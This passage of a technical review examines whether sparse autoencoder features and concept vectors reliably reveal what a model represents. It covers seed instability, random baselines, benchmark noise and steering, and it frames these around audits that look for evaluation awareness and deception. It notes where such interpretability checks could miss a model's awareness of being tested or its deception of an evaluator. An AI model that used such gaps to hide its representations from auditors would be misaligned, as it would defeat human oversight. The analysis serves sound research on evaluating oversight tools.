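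TCAV scores can therefore contradict each other. In one network, "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at every layer. Complete disagreement between layers was rare, but for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in the artificial images, and 14% of those tested on ordinary photographs, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest about whether the influence was positive or negative. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) proposes a variant that was usually more consistent, though it was still least consistent in the middle layers. An audit that reads features at a single layer, as Anthropic's did, can't reveal such disagreements.

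The choice of negative examples also matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and made vectors for clinical concepts such as "irregular vascular structures". With random skin images as negatives, the classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Using negatives that doctors had labelled as lacking the structure raised accuracy to 60–75%. But with these negatives, the vector for regular vascular structures was more similar to the one for irregular vascular structures than to any other, probably because the two concepts had the same negatives and so both vectors mostly represented "some vascular structure is present".

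Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors supported a meaningful TCAV score, although the scores looked medically sensible. Irregular structures scored highly for malignant lesions, and the scores agreed across layers and hardly changed with the choice of negative examples. An analyst who judged the explanation by its plausibility would have accepted it.

Anthropic's later method for finding dictionary features also relies on negative examples, since it compares texts with and without a concept. If the texts without deception are also calmer, the comparison could pick out a feature for agitation instead of deception.

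Concepts that occur together in the data can end up in one vector. In one version of the artificial images, red things were always triangles, though triangles could have other colours. The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles, but "red" also had a high TCAV score for it in this version. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score misleading because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour. This shows that red wasn't necessary, but the network could still have used it as extra evidence, since red always indicated a triangle in those images.

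### The text that trains a dictionary

Training a dictionary requires choosing text to run the model on. The interim report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tests how much that choice matters by comparing two dictionaries trained on the same middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One used 400 million tokens of the Pile, a broad collection of mostly web pages and documents, and the other 400 million tokens of conversations with chatbots. Both had 32,768 features and the same settings.

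Each dictionary did better on the kind of text it was trained on. On conversations, the chat dictionary explained 81% of the variance with 57 active features per token, while the Pile dictionary explained 75% with 75 active features per token.

The difference was greater for a concept that matters to safety. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, which strongly affects whether the model refuses. The researchers tried to rebuild this direction from a few features of each dictionary. They needed more than 32 features of the Pile dictionary to do better than a single feature of the chat dictionary.

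The features also looked different. The chat dictionary's most important feature for the task fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile dictionary's most important feature often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and its second most important fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The single Pile feature that best matched the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers attribute this to the Pile containing few harmful instructions but many mentions of harm.

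They also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version before chat training. The training text affected how well a dictionary reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction more than the model version did. A dictionary trained on the base model using conversations reconstructed that direction better than one trained on the chat model using the Pile.

This was one small model with one dictionary per condition, so some of the difference could be due to chance. But there is a plausible mechanism, since *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that dictionaries are organised around the most common word sequences in their training data. In one dictionary for GPT-2, 76% of features responded to some single token, and reconstruction was better for common sequences than for rare ones.

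An auditor who searches a dictionary trained on the Pile for a feature about refusing harmful requests might find only the one about bombs. If that feature didn't activate on a harmful request that used no alarming words, she could conclude that the model hadn't recognised the harm, when the missing activation was due to the dictionary's training data.

### The text behind the descriptions

A feature's description can fit one collection of text and fail on another. Here is an invented example. A feature fires on 80% of passages that contain a made-up scenario and 20% of passages that contain machine-generated logs, and never on anything else. In the collection used to write descriptions, 10% of passages contain a made-up scenario and 1% contain logs. The scenarios' share of all the passages that activate the feature is then

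$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.8}{0.10 \times 0.8 + 0.01 \times 0.2} \approx 98\%,$$

so "fictional scenario" is an excellent description. But suppose the auditor reads the feature on coding transcripts, where 1% of passages contain a made-up scenario and 60% contain logs. Now the scenarios' share is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.60 \times 0.2} \approx 6\%.$$

The feature hasn't changed, but its description is wrong for 94% of the passages on which it fires. A detection score wouldn't reveal this if its test passages came from the same collection as those used to write the description. Neuron 239, with its pool tables and horses, may be another example of this problem.

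*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tests whether features keep their apparent meaning on new text. It looks for features of Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question can be answered, a concept that shows up differently in different kinds of question. Within one dataset, ordinary classifiers on the model's activations did better than the features. The features transferred inconsistently to other datasets. A feature that separates answerable from unanswerable questions in one collection may therefore do so because of something specific to that collection.

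*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, also covers covariate shift, in which a classifier learns from one kind of text and is tested on another. Features sometimes did better than ordinary methods on individual datasets, but here too, adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain, even though features exist before anyone collects labels and so might be expected to have an advantage on new text. They also looked promising for spotting accidental patterns in the labels, but the researchers got similar results with simpler methods.

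### The transcripts and the model version under audit

Dictionaries take a lot of compute to train, so researchers often train one on one version of a model and apply it to another. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o with documents like those in the model's original training data. The researchers then applied it to conversations with later versions, so both the text and the model differed from those used to train the dictionary.

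In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separately measured the effects of changing a dictionary's input text and changing the model it is applied to. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time, on the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from general text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The increase was very small for the Qwen dictionaries, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already seen many conversations.

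Reconstruction carried over well, but the base and chat versions often activated different features. The researchers ran both versions on identical text and selected the 13–17% of tokens where the activations differed most. For each token, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. This ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so if each version had 100 active features, the two would share between 18 and 67 of them.

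A case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B listed the 64 features that fired more on harmful than on harmless instructions in the chat model, and did the same for the base model. Only five features were on both lists. Most features that signalled a harmful request in the chat model did so much less, or not at all, in the base model, so a description written from the base model's activations could easily fail to mention harm.

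Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reuses existing concepts in new situations. If so, an auditor could keep using the old description of a feature, because it would still be true when the feature fired somewhere new. But the same numbers would result if a direction had come to represent something else. To tell which happened, someone would have to check what the features respond to in the fine-tuned model.

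Anthropic checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable across snapshots of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but this check would catch only the cruder failures. Such failures do occur. For example, *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, reports that base-model dictionaries worked about as well in the instruction-tuned version as dictionaries trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied published dictionaries to models compressed by removing some of their weights. When one method removed half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. When a cruder method removed half, unexplained variance reached 7.7%, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. An auditor who saw fewer worrying features in that compressed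 model might only be seeing the overall drop in active features.

#### Small changes to the text

A small change to the text can also change which features are active, even in the same model. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) put up to five adjectives in front of a noun, for example changing "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel". If features represented the properties of the object described, adding "yellow" should activate a feature for yellow and leave the shovel features unchanged.

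They built 200 such sequences and compared the features active on the noun itself. Adding adjectives typically deactivated 20–60% of the features that had been active without them. The loss grew with each added adjective, and models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters showed broadly the same pattern. Feature absorption probably isn't the main cause, because Matryoshka autoencoders, which resist it, behaved much like the others.

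In the middle layers of the main model studied, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. Around 80% of those were close to their threshold on the noun, so the model hadn't strongly suppressed them. The information may therefore have moved or weakened slightly instead of disappearing, which makes a single inactive reading less informative. If a feature for rule-breaking is inactive on one token of a suspicious plan, an auditor should check nearby tokens, other layers and slightly reworded prompts before concluding anything.

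### Random seeds

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If the dictionary were a list of the model's own concepts, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a partner in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

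Only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some unshared features were interpretable. One had the description "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and a detection score of 0.87, but its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to fragments of words. Features that recurred in more dictionaries had better scores on average, but a good score doesn't show that another run would find the same feature.

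Overlap depends heavily on the type of autoencoder and its settings. It fell when Paulo and Belrose increased the number of features or let more be active, and rose with longer training. It was higher for standard autoencoders than for TopK ones. Larger dictionaries contain more rare features, which are harder to recover according to the theory of atomic features, so their lower overlap conflicts with that theory only where it involves common features.

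#### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how often individual features recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature, calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a match. The average was about 75%, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures. But the model, layer and dictionary size all differed, and Gerasimov and colleagues used a less strict test that compared only decoder directions.

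Features tended to recur in either nearly all runs or almost none. About 52% were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Stable features accounted for most of what the dictionary reconstructed and most of its effect on the model's predictions. Unstable features fired less than half as often, and their descriptions were more often about word fragments, punctuation or capital letters. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy.

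This is moderately encouraging for audits, since a "fictional content" feature sounds more like the stable kind. But deception is rare in most text, and rarer features were less stable. Nobody has measured how often a feature for deceiving an evaluator recurs.

Unstable directions from different runs lay mostly in the same subspace of the activation space, which had fewer dimensions than the subspace that stable features occupied. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features with directions spread across the whole space and 20 crowded into a single plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, while the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Different runs found the plane but divided it differently, much as dictionaries P and Q did with the same four prompts. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this needn't explain every unstable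 feature in a real model.

#### Remedies

Stability often costs some accuracy in reconstruction. With about 60 active features, Gerasimov and colleagues got these results on GPT-2:

| Type of autoencoder | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
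| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Longer training helped only up to a point. Even with 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK features remained unstable.

The researchers also pooled the features of several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new dictionary with the ones that recurred most. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. The method's main drawback is that it requires training several dictionaries first. It also discards the features that recur least, which is a problem if one of them is the only feature for a rare concept.

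Another approach, archetypal dictionaries, ties each direction to representative points in the data, so the starting weights have less influence. Fel and colleagues developed it for image models. Other proposals order the features by importance or group them by how often they should fire.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected instead that a dictionary trained on text foreign to the model may pick up accidental patterns that change from run to run. They therefore had each model generate its own training text. On Pythia 2.8B, which had no instruction training, two dictionaries shared 29% of their features when trained on the model's own text and 13% when trained on a collection of instructions. But the method brought no improvement over ordinary web text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap was 9% with the model's own text and 9–11% with web text. Short training may explain part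 of these low figures, since the Llama dictionaries were trained on only 150 million tokens.

Training a dictionary on transcripts about deception could make the right feature more likely to form. But the comparison with instructions suggests that the features may be less reproducible if the transcripts are unlike anything the model normally handles.

### What instability refutes

Ramaswamy and colleagues' two vectors for "ceiling" detected ceilings with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.93, but the cosine similarity between them was only 0.27. The AUCs show that the network's activations carried information about ceilings, even though the vectors differed. The low similarity casts doubt on whether either vector is the network's own direction for ceilings.

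The same reasoning applies to a sparse dictionary. If a feature fires on transcripts that an auditor knows to contain a concept, but not on well-matched transcripts without it, that is evidence for a presence claim even if no other seed produces the feature. Paulo and Belrose make a similar distinction when they call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and reject the idea that it lists all the features a model truly uses.

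But this defence depends on labelled transcripts. If the auditor's only evidence is that the feature has a suitable description, she has no independent reason to think the concept is there. It is then a serious objection that a second dictionary divides the same activations differently. Evaluation awareness is a hard case, because she can label which transcripts are tests but not which ones the model takes to be tests.

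Claims that compare features within a dictionary are more vulnerable to a change of seed. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, "Fake or suspicious content" grew more than any other feature on two sets of honeypots. Another seed might have split it into two features that each grew too little to rank first. The audit's contrastive vectors were a partial check, because they didn't come from the dictionary and inhibiting them also reduced the model's remarks about tests. Repeating the ranking with a dictionary trained from another seed would be a more direct check.

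The effect of steering or ablating a feature depends on its exact direction, so a matching feature in another dictionary may not have the same effect. At the usual threshold for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.7, ablating one direction removes only $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of the squared length of a vector along the other. An auditor who wants to claim that a concept causes a behaviour should therefore repeat the steering or ablation with each dictionary's version of the feature.

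An auditor who wants to claim that a concept is absent could train more dictionaries with different random seeds to reduce the chance of missing its feature. If the feature turned up in 30% of runs, seven runs would give her a better than 90% chance of finding it at least once, but if it turned up in only 5%, she would need 45. More runs would not make up for gaps in the training text, which they would all share. If harmful instructions were as rare in that text as they are in the Pile, every dictionary could lack a clean feature for refusing.

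## Whether standard tests distinguish learned features from random ones

A feature can recur across seeds, have a fluent description and score well on a benchmark, and still reveal little about what the model learned. To interpret a good score, an auditor needs to know how often something random scores just as well. Users of concept vectors have had such a comparison since TCAV appeared. The most thorough comparisons for sparse dictionaries date from 2025 and 2026, and they found that several standard tests were poor at distinguishing learned features from random ones.

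### Random vectors in TCAV

A single TCAV score can be high by luck. The crow photographs in a test set tend to have similar gradients, because the network classifies them all the same way. A random vector therefore often points along nearly all of these gradients or against nearly all of them, which gives a score close to 1 or 0. Only the average over many random vectors is close to 0.5.

Kim and colleagues' significance test refits each concept vector many times, each time against different random pictures. It therefore rules out concepts whose apparent importance depends on which random pictures the analyst used. A collection of pictures with nothing in common should fail the test.

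The test can't rule out a wrong name for the concept. Every refit uses the same concept pictures, so anything else those pictures share affects all 500 refits. In Nicolson and colleagues' artificial images, "red" scored highly for striped triangles because red things were always triangles, and more random pictures would not have changed that. The test is also a poor guide to the size of an effect. If scores vary between refits with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 500 has a standard error of about 0.009, so even an average of 0.52 counts as significant.

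### Faithfulness measures that random explanations pass

The same kind of check can be applied to a whole explanation. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, Kumar and Ahuja examine how researchers measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what a network computes. They build a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the network's outputs from the explanation alone, and measure how far its predictions are from the network's actual outputs.

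An explanation of this kind gives each possible answer $i$ a few concept directions and an importance $\alpha_{ik}$ for each. If $p_{ik}(h)$ is the strength of concept $k$ in the final layer's activations $h$, the surrogate's score for answer $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, p_{ik}(h).$$

The last step of an image classifier already has this form. If the weights for "crow" are $(3, 4)$, the concept direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and its importance is 5. Activations of $(2, 1)$ have a strength of 2 along that direction, so the surrogate gives $2 \times 5 = 10$, the same as the network if we ignore a constant. This step therefore has a perfect explanation, which we can deliberately make worse by replacing the importances, or both the importances and the directions, with random numbers.

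Kumar and Ahuja did this with a network that recognises 101 kinds of object. They applied their own measure and two older ones. One older measure is the method behind Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, which trains a small network to turn concept scores back into activations. The other comes from ICE, which finds concepts by factorising activations. The table shows how often each surrogate's top answer matched the network's.

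| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Kumar and Ahuja | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

A random explanation scored far better than a perfect one on Yeh and colleagues' measure. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the small network with a different loss, the network scored about 6% in all three cases. A component that learns can extract answers from random directions, as a classifier did from Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts, and it can also fail to train on good directions. ICE's measure doesn't use the importances, so errors in them don't affect the score.

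The 97.5% in the bottom row shows that matching the top answer is too easy a test even with a good surrogate. Kumar and Ahuja therefore also compare all the probabilities, defining the error as half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives crow 0.7 and raven 0.3, and the surrogate gives each 0.5, the error is 0.2. Random importances had an error of 0.86 and the fully random explanation 0.88, compared with 0 for the perfect one.

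They then compared seven ways of finding concepts, allowing each method only five concepts per answer. A sparse autoencoder had the lowest error on the object task, at 0.195, and the next best method had 0.384. The autoencoder still misplaced about a fifth of the probability, although its top answer was right 99.2% of the time. On a task of predicting facial attributes, the autoencoder reached 81.9% accuracy and another method reached 96.6%.

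These results favor autoencoders over older methods. But the measure works only at the final layer, where the remaining computation is linear, so it can't be used to score Anthropic's audit dictionaries, which come from earlier layers.

### Dictionaries for untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the explanation. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so its dictionary should score low on a metric meant to detect learned features. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 32 active features on each layer they studied in Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

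They randomised the models in three ways. The first version replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. The second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output. The third was the model as its developers had initialised it, before training. As a control, they also ran the trained model with a fresh random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that two occurrences of "ring" had unrelated vectors.

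For each dictionary, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens fit the description. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also more similar between the trained and randomised versions than between either and the control.

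Part of the explanation is that a randomised network gives "ring" the same vector each time, and later layers often keep it distinguishable from others, even though the vector is meaningless. A dictionary can then learn a feature for "ring", and a language model can describe it perfectly. Heap and colleagues found that features of randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. Features of the trained models responded to more tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they became more abstract, but the standard scores did not capture this difference.

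Part of the overlap may therefore come from the description pipeline. A description like "the word 'ring'" gets full credit because few of the passages without the feature contain that word. If those passages also contained "ring" in another sense, the test would be much harder for features that track single tokens and might separate the models better.

Trained and random models don't always score alike, either. Randomised versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that description scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because the concepts in language are already sparse in the input.

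The description "the word 'ring'" deserves its good score, since the random network does carry that information. But the score isn't evidence that the model learned to compute anything. If a feature labelled "this is a test" responds only to words like "scenario" and "evaluate", an auditor could get a high description score for it even from a model that has learned nothing.

### Dictionaries with random parts

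Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial data showed how many features a dictionary can miss, also ran a test on real language models. They kept the trained model but stopped either the encoder or the decoder of the autoencoder from learning freely, which gave three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every decoder direction is random and stays fixed, while the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more. The encoder learns freely.
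- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions are random and fixed, and only the thresholds for firing and the decoder learn.

If training discovers meaningful features, an ordinary autoencoder should clearly beat all three. The main comparison used dictionaries of 73,728 features for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 features active per token.

To test interpretability, the researchers used GPT-4o mini to describe 200 randomly chosen features from each dictionary and to compute detection scores. The paper's summary gives an average accuracy of 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary. For sparse probing, the researchers picked the single feature that best separated examples of a concept from other examples, and measured its accuracy as a classifier. The baseline scored 0.69 and the trained dictionary 0.72. For causal editing, they tried to change one fact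 about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. The baseline scored slightly higher on this test, at 0.73 against 0.72.

These figures come from different baselines, so together they make the baselines look stronger than any single one is. The 0.69 is from the frozen decoder, and the 0.87 and 0.73 are from the soft-frozen decoder.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
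|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained dictionary on everything. Across three model layers and several versions of each baseline, the trained dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

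#### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder's directions can also change substantially during training. A unit-length direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$, so it could have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction. Random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.8 to any given feature, but partial alignment may be enough to score well.

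Tightening the limit to 0.95 cut the possible learned component to about 0.31, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. So most of each score doesn't depend on learned decoder directions. It could still depend on the encoder, which both decoder baselines train without restriction. An encoder can learn to activate a feature in response to deadlines even if the feature's decoder direction is random.

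The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline for this reason, and the tests partly distinguished it from the trained dictionary. Only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7, while the trained dictionary's average was 0.90. Its probing score was 0.64, which is 0.08 lower than the trained dictionary's but still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Among more than 70,000 random features, at least one will often correlate with the concept by chance.

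The editing test has a different weakness. Its score averages how often the intended fact changed and how often other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about $(0 + 1)/2 = 0.5$. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, the test could hardly distinguish a good dictionary from a useless one. A frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing scored 0.485 on editing, while a trained dictionary of the same type scored 0.527.

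#### What the researchers concluded

In the February 2026 version, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders in their current state do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the later version, they conclude that passing the standard tests is not enough to show that a decomposition is meaningful, and they call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The later conclusion fits the experiments much better. If random and trained dictionaries get similar scores, either the trained features or the tests are poor, and the useless dictionary that scored 0.485 suggests that at least one of the tests is poor.

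### Noise in the benchmark

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six SAEBench measures, including those for interpretability, probing and editing. It runs each measure five times on the same published dictionary, changing only the evaluation's random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores from two single runs have to differ by about $3.93s$ before the difference is reliable.

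| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing a false association, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted damage to one classifier, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues' trained and frozen dictionaries differed by 0.03 on probing, less than the 0.035 needed for significance in a single run. They averaged over three training runs, which reduces noise, but the difference still wasn't significant. The interpretability gap is small but probably real, because it is larger than evaluation noise.

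The two measures at the bottom have worse problems. To test the removal of a false association, researchers train a classifier on biased examples, like the earlier biographies of nurses and professors, then ablate the features linked to gender and see how much bias disappears. To test targeted damage, they ablate the features that matter most to one classifier and check that other classifiers still work. When Chanin followed four dictionaries through training and ablated 500 features, both scores fell as training went on, so judged by these scores, an untrained dictionary would be best. On artificial data with known features, when many features were ablated, the score for removing false associations fell as true quality rose.

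He also trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder from three seeds each. The variants differed by clearly more than chance on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On many of the other scores, a different variant came out best for each seed, so a developer who tested each variant once would mostly be choosing between them by luck.

Probing on 113 datasets was the best measure, which makes sense because it averages over far more concepts. Chanin couldn't check the interpretability score against known features, because artificial features have no meaning to describe. But developers rely on that score most when they name features for an audit.

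### What passing a test is worth

The value of a test depends on how often artefacts pass it. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of real features pass an interpretability test and 87% of artefacts do. A pass multiplies the odds that a feature is real by

$$\frac{0.90}{0.87} \approx 1.03.$$

An auditor who was 50% confident that a feature was real would be 50.8% confident after it passed the test. The feature would have to pass 68 independent tests of this quality to multiply the odds that it is real by ten. If real features passed a different test just as often but only 10% of artefacts did, a single pass would multiply the odds by nine and raise her confidence from 50% to 90%.

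These are pass rates, while the published 0.90 and 0.87 are average scores, which don't show directly how strong the evidence is. Suppose half of the trained features scored 0.98 and half scored 0.82, while every frozen feature scored 0.87. The averages would be 0.90 and 0.87, but a score of 0.98 would be excellent evidence because no frozen feature reached it. If the two sets of scores were spread the same way, a high score would be very weak evidence. An auditor needs the full distribution of scores for both dictionaries, and system cards don't report one for random features.

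A frozen feature can still support a presence claim if it does well on labelled examples, as can a feature that doesn't recur across seeds. The random baselines cast more doubt on the claim that the model itself uses the feature as a unit, and testing that claim requires experiments that change the model.

### What ablation and steering establish

If ablating a feature changes an answer, the model's output depended on that direction for that prompt. If steering changes the answer, adding the direction was enough to change it. Neither result shows that the feature's description identifies the part of the direction that mattered. Kumar and Ahuja also object to deletion in general, because it's unclear what value means "absent" and the altered activations may be unlike any that occur naturally, which can make the network behave unpredictably.

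Random controls partly address this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a random word or applying an invented rule. They kept only the examples that the model got right, found the features active in at least 90% of those examples, and ablated these features together. For comparison, they ablated 20 other sets, each containing the same number of different features that fired about as often and as strongly.

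In one task, the prompt assigned labels to random sets of words and the model had to give the right label. Ablating nine chosen features of a TopK dictionary cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating random sets of features left it at 93.6% on average. Ablating the chosen features also did more damage than ablating the average random set in the other eleven combinations of task and dictionary, but the difference was sometimes small. With a standard dictionary on the copying task, accuracy was 95.7% after the targeted ablation and 98.3% after the random ones.

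This is strong evidence that the sets matter. Frozen features would cast doubt on it only if they passed the same test. But an auditor usually needs to know what a single feature reliably does.

#### Effects that change with the prompt

Hoang and colleagues therefore ablated single features in many prompts and recorded the change in the model's scores for every possible next token. If $v_i$ is the direction of that change in prompt $i$, scaled to length 1, the consistency over $n$ prompts is

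$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k.$$

A feature that always pushes the output the same way has $C = 1$. If removing a feature makes "yes" more likely in two of four prompts and less likely in the other two, by the same amount, then $C = -1/3$, and the average effect is zero even though removing the feature changed the output in all four prompts.

Few features had one consistent effect. Features involved in following the prompt mostly had scattered effects, which makes sense if they help to copy whatever word the prompt contains. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had less scattered effects, but these usually still covered several directions. A feature can therefore have a good description and matter to the output without giving an auditor a dependable way to control the model. Mythos Preview's "unsafe and risky code" feature may be an example, since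 turning it up and turning it down both reduced the same behaviour.

Other features describe the input well but have little effect on the output. Hoang and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues' distinction between input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, and output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. An input feature for deception could detect deceptive text fairly well but be useless for testing whether a representation of deception has any effect.

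#### Features that match but never fire

A feature's decoder direction may also match a property even though the feature never responds to it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a tiny network that stored 22 artificial properties well in eight dimensions, then trained a TopK dictionary on it. Every property matched a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, but two of the matched features, both with similarities above 0.999, never fired when their property was present.

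The network had stored these properties as the exact opposites of two others. Suppose "test" is $(1, 0)$ and "real use" is $(-1, 0)$. A feature pointing along $(1, 0)$ can fire for "test" but stays at zero for "real use", because activations can't be negative. Researchers often ignore the sign when they compare directions, so the feature appears to match both properties. Steering it to a negative value produces "real use", but ablating it has no effect on "real use" inputs, and an auditor can't use it to monitor for that property.

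This failure is easy to prevent by keeping the sign and checking that the feature fires on real examples. It is probably also less common than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says that up to 77% of the features that passed the similarity threshold in a poor dictionary were inert, but most of the 17 matches behind that figure had not passed the threshold. When Bal repeated the experiment with a stricter setup, 3 of 18 matches were inert. In a published dictionary for GPT-2, only 7 of 83 concepts had a good match, and one of those 7 matches never fired.

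### Whether simpler methods steer better

The best-known negative result on steering comes from the benchmark *AxBench* (2025), on which Wu and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning beat dictionary features. It gives a model ordinary instructions while a method pushes a given concept, such as baseball, into the answers. GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$, and an answer with a 0 on any rating scores 0.

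Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that Wu and colleagues had tested dictionaries whose features were badly labeled. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and matched each tag to the feature that best predicted it, instead of asking a language model to describe the features. They also discarded features with little direct effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

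With these changes, steering Gemma 2 9B with features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. It still did worse than prompting, so the paper's subtitle, which says that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines", overstates the main result. The reply also changed the labels, the choice of features and the tuning all at once, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all features. It also used concepts for which a good feature existed. The two results are compatible if dictionaries contain some features that steer well but that ordinary descriptions don't identify.

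That matters more to an auditor than the ranking does. She wants to suppress a representation, not make a model talk about baseball, and prompting is no substitute because telling a model that it isn't being tested may not remove its representation of being tested. If steering with a feature labeled "evaluation awareness" doesn't change the model's behavior, the reply gives her good reason to suspect the label before she concludes that being tested makes no difference to the model.

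The steering results are also weak evidence of what these features do at ordinary strengths, because Jørgensen and Hansen set activations to fixed values between 100 and 575 on every token and chose whichever worked best.

### Tests that would discriminate

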